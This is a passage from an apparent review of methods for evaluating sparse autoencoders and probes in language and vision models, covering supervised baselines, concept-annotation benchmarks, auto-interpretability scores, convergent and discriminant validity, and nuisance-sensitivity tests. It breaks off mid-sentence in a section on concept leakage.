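An early attempt at a common test used the supervised method as the standard. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears once. The paper describes each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

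For each value of each attribute, they computed a feature direction by averaging:

u(Mary) = (mean activation over sentences whose answer is Mary) − (mean activation over all sentences)

An activation is then approximately the overall mean plus three of these directions, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). The overall mean cancels out, so this edit adds the difference-in-means between Anna sentences and Mary sentences.

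The benchmark compared each edit with a stronger intervention, which replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence about Anna. The supervised edits led to the same prediction as this replacement more than 80% of the time. Edits using SAEs trained only on such sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they had to change more features. Edits using SAEs trained on ordinary web text often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect.

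The SAEs lost even though the test was lenient. For every sentence, a search guided by the target activation could pick a new set of latents, so no latent had to represent "Mary" in general. Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE with a frozen decoder. It did much worse than the ordinary SAE trained on the same sentences, but about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

However, the benchmark assumes from the start that the supervised dictionary works well. Before testing any SAE, the researchers had to find attributes for which it did, so they would have discarded a task on which it failed. The supervised dictionary also passes their interpretability test by definition, because each of its directions belongs to one attribute value. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that human-chosen attributes may miss useful features, and that they didn't tune the SAEs exhaustively.

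The reference still helped explain why the SAEs fell short. In one part of the model, both names affected the prediction about equally, yet the SAEs learned many features for the name that appears once and few for the repeated one. The supervised directions for the repeated name were slightly shorter. When the researchers subtracted part of the longer directions from the activations, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. An SAE can therefore miss a concept the model uses if another concept in the same activations has a slightly longer direction.

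### References from human labels

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first predicts concepts people have labelled, such as "red wing", and then identifies the object from those predictions alone. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, used these models' concept directions as a partial reference for SAEs. They argue that a good dictionary should contain the human concepts but may also contain many others.

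Their first measure, coverage, takes each human concept direction v and looks for the closest vector v̂ that a few SAE directions can form with non-negative coefficients:

coverage = (sum of ‖v̂‖² over all concepts) / (sum of ‖v‖² over all concepts)

The other measures are how well a linear model predicts the concept scores from the latents (R²), how often the most active latents on an image match its most active concepts (F1), and how closely single latents align with single concepts. For the vision model DINOv2, they compared a trained SAE with a randomly initialised one, on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird photographs:

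| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.010 | 0.868 | 0.139 | 0.737 |
| R² | 0.767 | 0.267 | 0.860 | 0.771 |
| F1 | 0.151 | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.090 |
| Alignment | 0.353 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.102 |

The random SAE easily beats the trained SAE on coverage. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle can be combined with non-negative coefficients to reach any point in the plane, whatever that point represents, and many random directions do something similar in a larger space. Trained directions are concentrated where activations lie, so they reach less of the space. On birds, the random SAE also has 90% of the trained SAE's R². Without the random control, a researcher could have taken the trained SAE's coverage or R² as a sign that it had learned human concepts.

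Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. Their alignment measure also conflicts with their aim of using human concepts as only a partial reference. It scores each latent by its best match with a human concept, then averages over all latents, including those for concepts that nobody labelled. Suppose a dictionary has ten latents that match human concepts perfectly, then gains 90 good latents for other concepts, each with a best match of 0.1. The average falls from 1 to 0.19, although the original ten still match perfectly. Alignment did fall modestly in larger dictionaries, and the averaging could be part of the reason.

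In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) average over human concepts instead, so extra latents don't lower the score. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of DINOv2 and another vision model, CLIP. For each labelled attribute, such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three latents that together are active on the images with that attribute, counting an image as a match if any of them is active. If 100 images show birds with striped bellies and each of two latents is active on a different 50 of them and on no other images, each latent alone has an F1 of 100/150, or 0.67, but the pair has an F1 of 1.

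To allow for lucky matches, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also tested whether the chosen latents respond to the attribute itself, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator edited a photograph to give the same bird, say, a spotted breast instead of a plain one. A classifier and then a person checked the edits. The score is

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

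where a change is +1 if the matched latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 10, the first average is 0.5. If those for "plain" switch off in 40 and on in 10, the second is −0.3, and the score is 0.8 out of a possible 2.

Untrained SAEs and random activations both scored near zero on this test. The test also revealed matches that looked good only when judged by labels. For TopK SAEs, matching on the bird photographs kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A latent can match "spotted breast" because it responds to a species or background that often appears with spots, and a larger dictionary contains more such latents.

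Both studies measure interpretability by agreement with existing labels, so a latent for glossy feathers gets no credit if no annotator recorded gloss. Klotz and colleagues set most of their SAEs to 32 active latents per image because the bird photographs have about 32 labelled attributes on average, so the labels influenced the SAEs as well as the test. This probably helped the SAEs, since having about as many active latents as labels makes one-to-one matches more likely.

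### Concepts with many values

Most benchmarks test whether a concept is present or absent. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A good representation of "animals" should make a model write only about animals, and those animals should include reptiles and birds as well as dogs.

They compared ten methods on four models. Most of these methods produce a centre b and a set of directions, the columns of a matrix L. To steer, they draw a random point p and move the activation h part of the way towards it:

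p = Lz + b

h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

The entries of z are random numbers with mean zero, and α sets the strength. A judge model scores the outputs for the concept, fluency and following the instruction, as in AxBench, and the variety of animals or countries gives a fourth score. The overall result is the harmonic mean of the four, out of 2. These are the averages for Gemma-3-1B:

| Method | Centre of the random points | Score |
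|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means between pairs of values | mean of the concept's activations | 1.59 |
| Principal component analysis on the concept's texts | mean of the concept's activations | 1.58 |
| Mixture of factor analysers, trained on general text | centre of the matching cluster | 1.40 |
| Random directions | mean of the concept's activations | 1.39 |
| One difference-in-means direction | zero | 1.04 |
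| SAE latents | zero | 0.99 |
| Prompting | (none) | 0.98 |

Difference-in-means beats the SAE by 0.60, but random directions around the concept's mean beat it by 0.40, so most of the gap could come from the centre. When difference-in-means was limited to one direction and a centre of zero, like the SAE, it scored 1.04, which is level with the SAE given the spread across data splits. Appapogu and colleagues found that giving the other methods a centre of zero lowered their scores in all four models. Random directions around the mean did much worse on the three larger models than on Gemma-3-1B, so the learned directions matter more in the larger models.

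The sampling rule also puts SAEs at a disadvantage in another way. Latents are never negative, but sampling around zero makes each coefficient in z negative half the time. With four latents, all the coefficients are positive in only one sample out of 16, and the other samples push the activation away from at least one of the chosen latents. A fairer version would add the concept's mean to the SAE's points, or draw coefficients from the values the latents take.

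Supervision does not easily explain the high scores in the table, because the mixture of factor analysers learned its clusters from general text and needed labels only to choose one, as the SAE did. Principal component analysis did not use the labels of individual animals either, although all its texts related to the concept. On this model, the high-scoring methods differ from the low-scoring ones mainly in having a location as well as directions. Prompting was weak only on the smallest model. On the other three, it scored 1.80 to 1.87 for days of the week, ahead of every SAE.

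### What a list of known concepts leaves out

All these benchmarks start from a concept that someone has named. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. The tests that SAEs lose, such as detection and steering on AxBench, supply the concept, while the applications where SAEs do well use them to find concepts.

Their main example is hypothesis generation. Researchers have thousands of news headlines and know how many readers clicked on each, but not what attracts clicks. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines about surprise get more clicks". The researchers may already know what surprise is, but they didn't know that it predicts clicks.

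A benchmark's score is an average over its list of concepts, so a latent for anything outside the list can't raise the score.

Peng and colleagues also point out that a latent can be useful for discovery even if it makes too many errors to be a good detector. Suppose the latent for surprise is active on only half of the surprising headlines, so a detector based on it would miss the other half. It can still suggest the word "surprise" as a hypothesis. A person or a language model can then label every headline for surprise without using the latent, and check whether surprise predicts clicks.

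This argument is a convincing reason not to judge how well SAEs discover concepts by a loss on AxBench, but it is weaker evidence that they are good at discovery. Movva, Peng and others compared SAE hypotheses with those from language model prompting, topic models and short word sequences. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, which raters also found more helpful. But this comparison comes from the same group that makes the argument, and newer language models have probably overtaken the one used for the prompting baseline. Peng and colleagues also sorted existing results into known and unknown concepts after seeing which methods had won, and they accept that SAEs may also succeed with known concepts.

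Success with headlines also doesn't show how a model works, because a hypothesis about clicks can be true even if the model never uses the latent that suggested it. For claims about the model, Peng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began a line of verse ending in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions confirmed it. The study is good evidence of planning, but without testing a rival method on the same poem, it doesn't show that only dictionary learning could have found it.

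### A fair test of discovery

A discovery test has to check the methods' proposals against an answer withheld from them, such as a set of labels. For example, researchers could take film reviews with star ratings, use each method to propose 20 concepts that predict the rating, and have annotators label fresh reviews for every concept without knowing which method proposed it. A proposal counts if it predicts the ratings of the fresh reviews and isn't a rewording of another. With a 5% significance threshold, one in 20 worthless proposals would pass by chance on average, so the threshold has to be adjusted for the number of proposals.

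To test claims about a model, the researchers could train it to have an odd habit, such as praising every film with a certain actor, so that they know the right answer in advance. Each team would then have the same amount of time and compute to find the habit.

The SAE needs rivals that could plausibly do the same job:

| Baseline | What it means if it does as well as the SAE |
|---|---|
| Ask a language model to propose concepts after reading sample texts | The concepts were easy to guess or to notice. |
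| Short word sequences or a topic model | The vocabulary was enough. |
| Cluster the activations and name the clusters | The data fall into groups that a simpler method can find. |
| Name the raw coordinates or principal components | Training a dictionary added nothing. |
| Name the directions of a frozen dictionary | The search and the naming did the work. |

Every method compared should use the same language model to write names and the same number of proposals. The first baseline also allows the comparison to include supervised methods. A language model can propose 100 concepts and label examples of each, and researchers can then train a direction for each concept. If this produces more confirmed findings per dollar than an SAE, then the division between supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for unknown ones is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. If the SAE finds concepts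 the language model never proposes, that would be strong evidence for dictionary learning.

### The auto-interpretability score as a benchmark

The auto-interpretability score appears to avoid the problem of the concept list, because each latent gets its own description. It is also repeatable. Chanin ran SAEBench's version five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and the score had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Two single runs therefore need to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable, compared with 0.035 for probing with one latent. But Chanin could not check whether the score tracks SAE quality, because scoring requires natural text and the synthetic data with known features contain none.

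A result can have low random error and still be systematically wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a case in which the result depends on how the activations are prepared and which language models are used. Massive activations are enormous values that occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, they contribute to a single direction that accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations.

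This direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If it carries 99% of the variation and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss half of the remaining variation and still explain 99.5% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variation while missing 33% of the variation outside this direction.

It also affects which latents look important. The researchers ranked latents by how much the model's predictions suffer when a latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Many combinations of latents can rebuild one dominant direction, so each training run arrives at a different one. The researchers then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. They scored the 100 most important latents and 100 random ones, before and after this change.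 The score was the AUROC with which a language model predicted a latent's activity from its description:

| Latents | Qwen describes, Mistral judges | Mistral describes, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, most important, ordinary SAE | 0.470 | 0.665 |
| GPT-2, most important, direction removed | 0.727 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, random, ordinary SAE | 0.753 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2, random, direction removed | 0.757 | 0.720 |
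| Llama-3.1-8B, most important, ordinary SAE | 0.835 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most important, direction removed | 0.742 | 0.733 |

Removing the direction improves GPT-2's important latents by 0.257 when Qwen writes the descriptions and by 0.049 when the describing and judging models swap roles. The 95% intervals for the two figures don't overlap. The swap changes the describing and judging models together, so we can't tell which one matters more. In all eight models, the change had the same sign under both arrangements, so the swap never changed which of the two SAEs ranked higher, but the size of the change depended heavily on which models did the describing and judging.

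The choice of latents matters as much. Among random latents, removing the direction changed the score by at most about 0.03 in any model. A benchmark that samples latents at random would therefore barely detect a problem that is widespread among the most important latents. In Llama, the important latents became harder to describe after the direction was removed, so removing it doesn't improve interpretability in every model.

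The choice of negative examples also affects the score. The main test used random texts on which the latent was inactive. When the researchers instead used texts that activate a latent with a similar direction, the score of Pythia-6.9B's random latents fell from 0.812 to 0.700 with Qwen writing the descriptions. A description such as "praise" is enough to tell praise for a film from a weather report, but not from praise for a restaurant.

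### Does a better score mean a more useful SAE?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the auto-interpretability score predicts usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average auto-interpretability score and an average AxBench-style steering score, then checked whether the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

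Kendall's tau between the SAEs' auto-interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better auto-interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token. Tau was −0.22 with 520 active latents and −0.05 with 820, neither clearly different from zero. Even the positive values may partly reflect the quality of the descriptions, since both tests rely on them. A wrong description lowers the auto-interpretability score and makes the judge look for the wrong concept in the steered text.

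Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Part of this increase comes from trying several subsets of latents for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best.

They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a tau of −0.069. However, this tau measures the link with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score itself. Suppose two SAEs both score 0.3 after selection, one starting from 0.1 and the other from 0.2. The first gains 200% and the second 50%, although they now steer equally well. If more interpretable SAEs start higher, this alone will tend to make their percentage gains smaller. The result therefore doesn't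 justify Wang and colleagues' suggestion that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering latents. The figure of 0.298 is more solid, and it is too low to be a basis for choosing an SAE for steering by its auto-interpretability score.

### Scoring supervised directions in the same way

None of these auto-interpretability results includes a supervised direction. Wang and colleagues scored only SAE latents, as did the study of massive activations. An SAE's average score of 0.84 therefore doesn't show that it is more interpretable than a probe, because the probe has no score to compare. A label doesn't make a probe's direction interpretable either, though people often assume it does. The label describes what the researcher wanted the probe to find, and the probe may have learned to detect something else, such as punctuation.

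Some studies have tested both families with the same procedure, using labels in place of generated descriptions. Makelov and colleagues did this with their edits. Klotz and colleagues trained a logistic probe for each attribute and ran its yes-or-no predictions through the same matching and image-editing tests as the latents. On the bird photographs, every SAE scored well below the probes in matching. Some of that gap may come from the thresholds, because the probes learned theirs from labels, while any latent above zero counted as active.

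Auto-interpretability needs a similar adjustment before it can score a probe. A latent is zero on most tokens, while a projection onto a probe's direction is almost never zero. If every positive projection counts as activity, the direction may be active on half of all tokens, and no short description will fit. Researchers can instead set a threshold that makes the direction active as often as a typical latent. In an SAE with 73,728 latents and 160 active on each token, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. A strict threshold keeps only the clearest examples, so researchers should report the score at several activity rates.

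The right baseline for a sentiment probe is the latent selected for sentiment using the same labels, rather than a random sample of latents, which includes many for concepts that nobody would choose to name.

Each direction needs two scores, one using a description that a language model writes from the texts that activate the direction most, and one using the intended label. If a probe labeled "positive sentiment" scores 0.85 with the description "enthusiastic text with exclamation marks" and 0.6 with its label, it has a clear interpretation that differs from the label.

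## Convergent and discriminant validity

A direction can do well on a benchmark and still measure something other than the concept it is named after. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. A depression questionnaire can give stable scores and predict who seeks treatment, yet mainly measure anxiety, because the two often occur together. Psychologists therefore look for *convergent validity*, which is evidence that different methods of measuring the same concept agree, and *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that a measure does not also track a different concept.

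### A matrix of concepts and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check both kinds of validity at once. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations into one table. In a study of people, they might measure anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. To apply this to a language model, they could measure the sentiment and formality of texts, each with a probe and with an SAE latent. Each combination of trait and method gives every text a score, and the table shows how strongly any two sets of scores correlate.

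The matrix supports the validity of the measures if it meets four criteria:

1. Scores for the same concept from different methods correlate clearly and fairly strongly.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different concepts measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than those between different concepts measured by the same method.
4. The concepts correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. This needs at least three concepts.

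The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the others concern discriminant validity. Measures can fail the third because of *method variance*, which is correlation between scores that comes from a shared measuring method rather than a shared concept. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" get high scores on any questionnaire that counts "agree" answers. Latents have a similar problem when researchers take each latent's highest value over a text, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. Scores for sentiment and formality can then correlate because both tend to rise with text length.

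The next two matrices use invented numbers. In the first, 70% of the variation in every score comes from the concept, 10% from the method and 20% from random error. Sentiment and formality are unrelated in these texts, and so are the effects of the two methods. Two scores then correlate at 0.70 if they share only a concept and at 0.10 if they share only a method. Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation expected between repeats of the same measurement.

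| | Probe, sentiment | Probe, formality | Latent, sentiment | Latent, formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, sentiment | (0.80) | | | |
| Probe, formality | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| Latent, sentiment | 0.70 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Latent, formality | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

This matrix passes the first three criteria. In the second matrix, the concept accounts for only 10% of the variation and the method for 70%. Both methods now take the highest value over the text, so both depend on its length, and their effects correlate at 0.8.

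| | Probe, sentiment | Probe, formality | Latent, sentiment | Latent, formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, sentiment | (0.80) | | | |
| Probe, formality | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Latent, sentiment | 0.66 | 0.56 | (0.80) | |
| Latent, formality | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The probe and the latent still seem to agree about sentiment, with a correlation of 0.66 (0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70). But the probe's sentiment scores correlate more strongly with the formality scores from the same method (0.70), so the matrix fails the third criterion. A researcher who looked only at agreement between methods would find 0.70 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, and would have no reason to suspect that the second pair mostly measures length.

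### When the second method is not independent

Campbell and Fiske's approach requires independent methods, and a probe and a latent are often not independent. In the earlier example of reviews where exclamation marks accompany praise, a probe and a latent chosen with the same labels can both pick up the punctuation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either measures sentiment.

Two scores will agree to some extent just because both correlate with the label. If each correlates with it at 0.8 and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Reporting this agreement adds nothing to the two correlations with the label. Agreement among reviews with the same label is more informative, but it can also arise because both scores respond to exclamation marks.

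The latent is a better second method if the researcher picks it by its description before looking at any labels, or picks it using labels that other people gave to texts from another source. This makes the selection more independent, but both methods still use the same activations. If the model represents positive sentiment and enthusiasm along nearly the same direction, both scores will conflate them in the same way. A third method that doesn't use the activations, such as human ratings of each text, would help reveal this.

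### Two perfect scores that measure different things

Even a perfect AUROC can't rule out such a mixture, as Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Suppose a score should measure whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 if it does and 0 if it criticises the service, and let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for the food. Food sentiment is the nuisance here. Consider two scores:

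s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, the four kinds of review get these values:

| Service | Food | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only a review's opinion of the food changes s₂ by half the distance between the classes and doesn't change s₁.

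The proof holds however common each kind of review is. Even in a test set where good food and good service are unrelated, or usually occur apart, s₂ has an AUROC of 1. Balancing the test data helps against surface cues, but it would therefore not expose s₂. A control task with random labels would not expose it either, since a probe can compute s₂ without memorising anything.

### Edits that change only the nuisance

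To detect mixtures like s₂, Klein changed the nuisance in a text and measured how far the score moved. There were four settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Example of an edit | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | service sentiment | food sentiment | a person rewrites the opinion of the food | 41% of 210 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | "she" becomes "he", with a new first name | 93% of 1,561 |
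| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 58% of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | first person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 68% of 1,083 |

People had written the restaurant edits for an existing dataset, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models compared each pair of texts without knowing which was the original. Klein accepted an edit only if both models judged that the target had stayed the same and found no other serious problem. Both also had to agree that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. Among restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct.

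Any rewording might change a score slightly, so Klein also made *placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms and leave the target and the nuisance the same.

The probes used activations from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, averaged over each text. For each setting and model, Klein compared 70 standard probes, including difference-in-means and logistic regression, and fitted each to three samples of 2,000 texts. In the main experiment, the target and the nuisance went together in 90% of the training texts. Klein used five measures:

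- *Decodability* is the AUROC for the target when it is as strongly correlated with the nuisance as in training.
- *Leakage* measures how well the score predicts the nuisance when the target is held fixed. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over the two target classes. It is 0 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂.
- *Conflict* is the AUROC for the target on texts where the usual pairing is reversed, such as reviews with good service and bad food. Even s₂ gets 1 here, and so does a score that simply reverses the nuisance, so Klein treats this as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.
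- *Nuisance sensitivity* is the average change in the score after a nuisance-only edit, divided by the average gap between the two target classes. It is positive if the score moves in the direction that the training correlation would suggest. It is 0 for s₁ and α for s₂. Klein also reports the average size of the change regardless of direction, because opposite changes can cancel out.
- *Target sensitivity* is the same ratio for edits that change only the target. It gives convergent evidence and should be close to 1. Klein could measure it only for restaurant reviews.

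### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivities

Klein counted a probe as equivalent to the most accurate one if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lay within 0.01 of zero. For Qwen, the equivalent probes had these nuisance sensitivities:

| Setting | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
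| Occupation and gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |

In the worst case, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

Klein reports that equivalent probes differed in sensitivity by up to several-fold in three of the four settings. In the fourth, negation, every probe was only weakly sensitive. The size of the difference also depends on the model. On restaurant reviews, the most sensitive equivalent probe was about 1.5 times as sensitive as the least sensitive one for Qwen, and 2.5 times for Gemma, where sensitivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. For Qwen, it may matter more that none of the equivalent restaurant probes came close to ignoring the food.

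Accuracy did not show which probes to trust. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Responses to target edits did not show which probes to trust either. All the most accurate restaurant probes had good convergent evidence, because they responded strongly to a change in the opinion of the service, with target sensitivities of 0.84 to 1.19. But their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89, so some of them failed the discriminant test badly.

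The two Amazon settings help explain why. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). But after training with the same artificial correlation, the typical probe was more sensitive to first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The probes had learned the association between first-person words and sentiment from their training sample, even though it is almost absent in ordinary reviews. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, the average shift nearly disappeared for gender and for both Amazon nuisances.

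The problem was harder to fix in restaurant reviews. Even without the training correlation, Klein found that food edits changed Qwen's service score by a median absolute change of 0.25 of the class gap, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, though the placebo edits were smaller. Service and food sentiment also had similar directions in the activations, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one can partly measure the other even when its training labels are balanced.

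Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can reduce the problem without edited texts. For Qwen, choosing the probe with the best conflict score instead of the best decodability lowered the average sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13. Klein also trained probes after removing the nuisance direction from the activations. Adding these probes to the candidates lowered the sensitivity to 0.03, and the AUROC fell by only 0.002. On restaurant reviews, the same steps lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34, which is still high.

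The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as changing the meaning or breaking the text. The first-person edits were better, and the ranking of the probes stayed similar when Klein changed the filter, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the bad edits.

Klein did not test SAE features, and it isn't obvious how well they would perform. SAE training uses no labels, so a correlation in the labels can't change a latent's direction, but it can lead the search to the wrong latent. If opinions of food and service usually agree in the labelled reviews, a search for a service latent may pick one that tracks only opinions of food.

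The same edits would expose this mistake, because the chosen latent would respond to changes in the food but not in the service. However, the sensitivity ratio would be unstable when food and service are unrelated, because a food latent then has almost the same average value for good and bad service, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Klein avoids this problem by analysing only fairly accurate probes, and finds similar rankings when dividing by the spread of scores within each group instead. Researchers could also divide by this spread when testing latents.

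### A more lenient test

When two concepts are closely related, a measure of one may unavoidably depend on the other. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, therefore requires only that an algorithm predict its intended outcome better than one it is not supposed to predict. The method calibrates the score separately for each outcome and then tests whether the prediction error is reliably smaller for the intended one. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

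One of Coston's examples is a law school admissions model trained to hide the applicant's race. Its predictions correlated at 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with grades and passing the bar exam. The formal test could not establish that the model passed, although a simple comparison of the correlations would suggest that it did.

Coston's criterion would be easy to apply to probes and latents, but it is much weaker than a test of nuisance sensitivity. With α = 0.5 and equal numbers of the four kinds of review, s₂ has an AUROC of 1 for service and 0.75 for food. The score passes the criterion comfortably, although food still moves it by half the class gap. This relative criterion can catch a score that mainly measures the wrong concept, but it can miss one that measures a mixture of concepts.

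Both tests also check only the alternatives a researcher thinks to name. Truth probes, for example, are usually trained only on true and false statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes confidently labelled many of these true or false. The paper also found a separate signal in the activations for statements that are neither. A test limited to true and false statements would have missed that signal.

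### Steering one concept and moving others

*From Isolation to Entanglement* compares probes and SAEs on isolating several known concepts at once. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. In the 1,007 test sentences, the values were uncorrelated.

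They trained several SAE designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, along with a logistic probe for each value, such as "positive" or "past tense". For each value, they picked the latent that correlated most with the label in the training sentences, then measured its correlation with the label in the test sentences. They scored each probe's output the same way. A latent or probe that learned to detect science instead of positive sentiment would do badly, because the two were unrelated in the test sentences.

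Probes were stable up to a training correlation of 0.5 and got worse after that, but they did clearly better than SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations, scored lower than probes at low correlations but stayed stable even when the two values always occurred together. So probes were better at isolating a known concept unless the training data made two concepts nearly impossible to tell apart.

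The SAEs' main weakness was that they split concepts across latents. Probes generally improved little beyond about ten latents. But most individual latents were informative about only one concept, which suggests good discriminant validity.

Steering gave a different picture. The researchers set the best latent for each value to five times its highest activation in training, and used separate probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. They computed

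selectivity = |change in the target value| / (sum of |change| over all values of the other concepts)

where each change is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The averages were:

| SAE design | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

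These numbers look worse than they are because the denominator is a sum. For sentiment, it adds up the changes in eight other values: two voices, two tenses and four domains. If steering changes positive sentiment by 4 and each of the others by 1, the selectivity is 4/8 = 0.5. A selectivity of 0.25 would mean that the target changed about twice as much as the average unrelated value, so the side effects would still be large.

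More correlation in the SAE's training data did not consistently make steering less selective. With TopK, selectivity fell in Pythia and rose in Gemma. The side effects came from each latent moving several concepts by itself, not from latents interfering with each other, because steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more).

Given Klein's proof, some of the measured side effects could come from the probes. The researchers concluded otherwise because each final-layer probe was no better than chance at detecting the other concepts, but s₂ would pass the same check. With a threshold of 0.75, it classifies service perfectly, and if food and service are unrelated, its answers match the food only half the time. Its value still moves whenever the food changes. The probes probably don't explain all of the side effects, because the researchers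 trained them on uncorrelated data, and doing so removed most of the average sensitivity in Klein's experiments.

The study steered only SAE latents, so it doesn't show whether probe directions have smaller side effects. It also chose the latents using the same concept labels as the probes, so agreement between latents and probes would not be independent evidence. The study does show that a latent can be specific to one concept in the input and still affect several in the output.

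### Extra information in a concept score

A contaminated score can cause more trouble when another part of a system uses it, as in concept bottleneck models, whose final prediction depends on their concept scores. These scores can carry information about the final task that the concepts don't contain, which researchers call *concept leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If the score for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

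Their main measure compares the information that a model's score ĉᵢ and the true concept cᵢ provide about the final label y:

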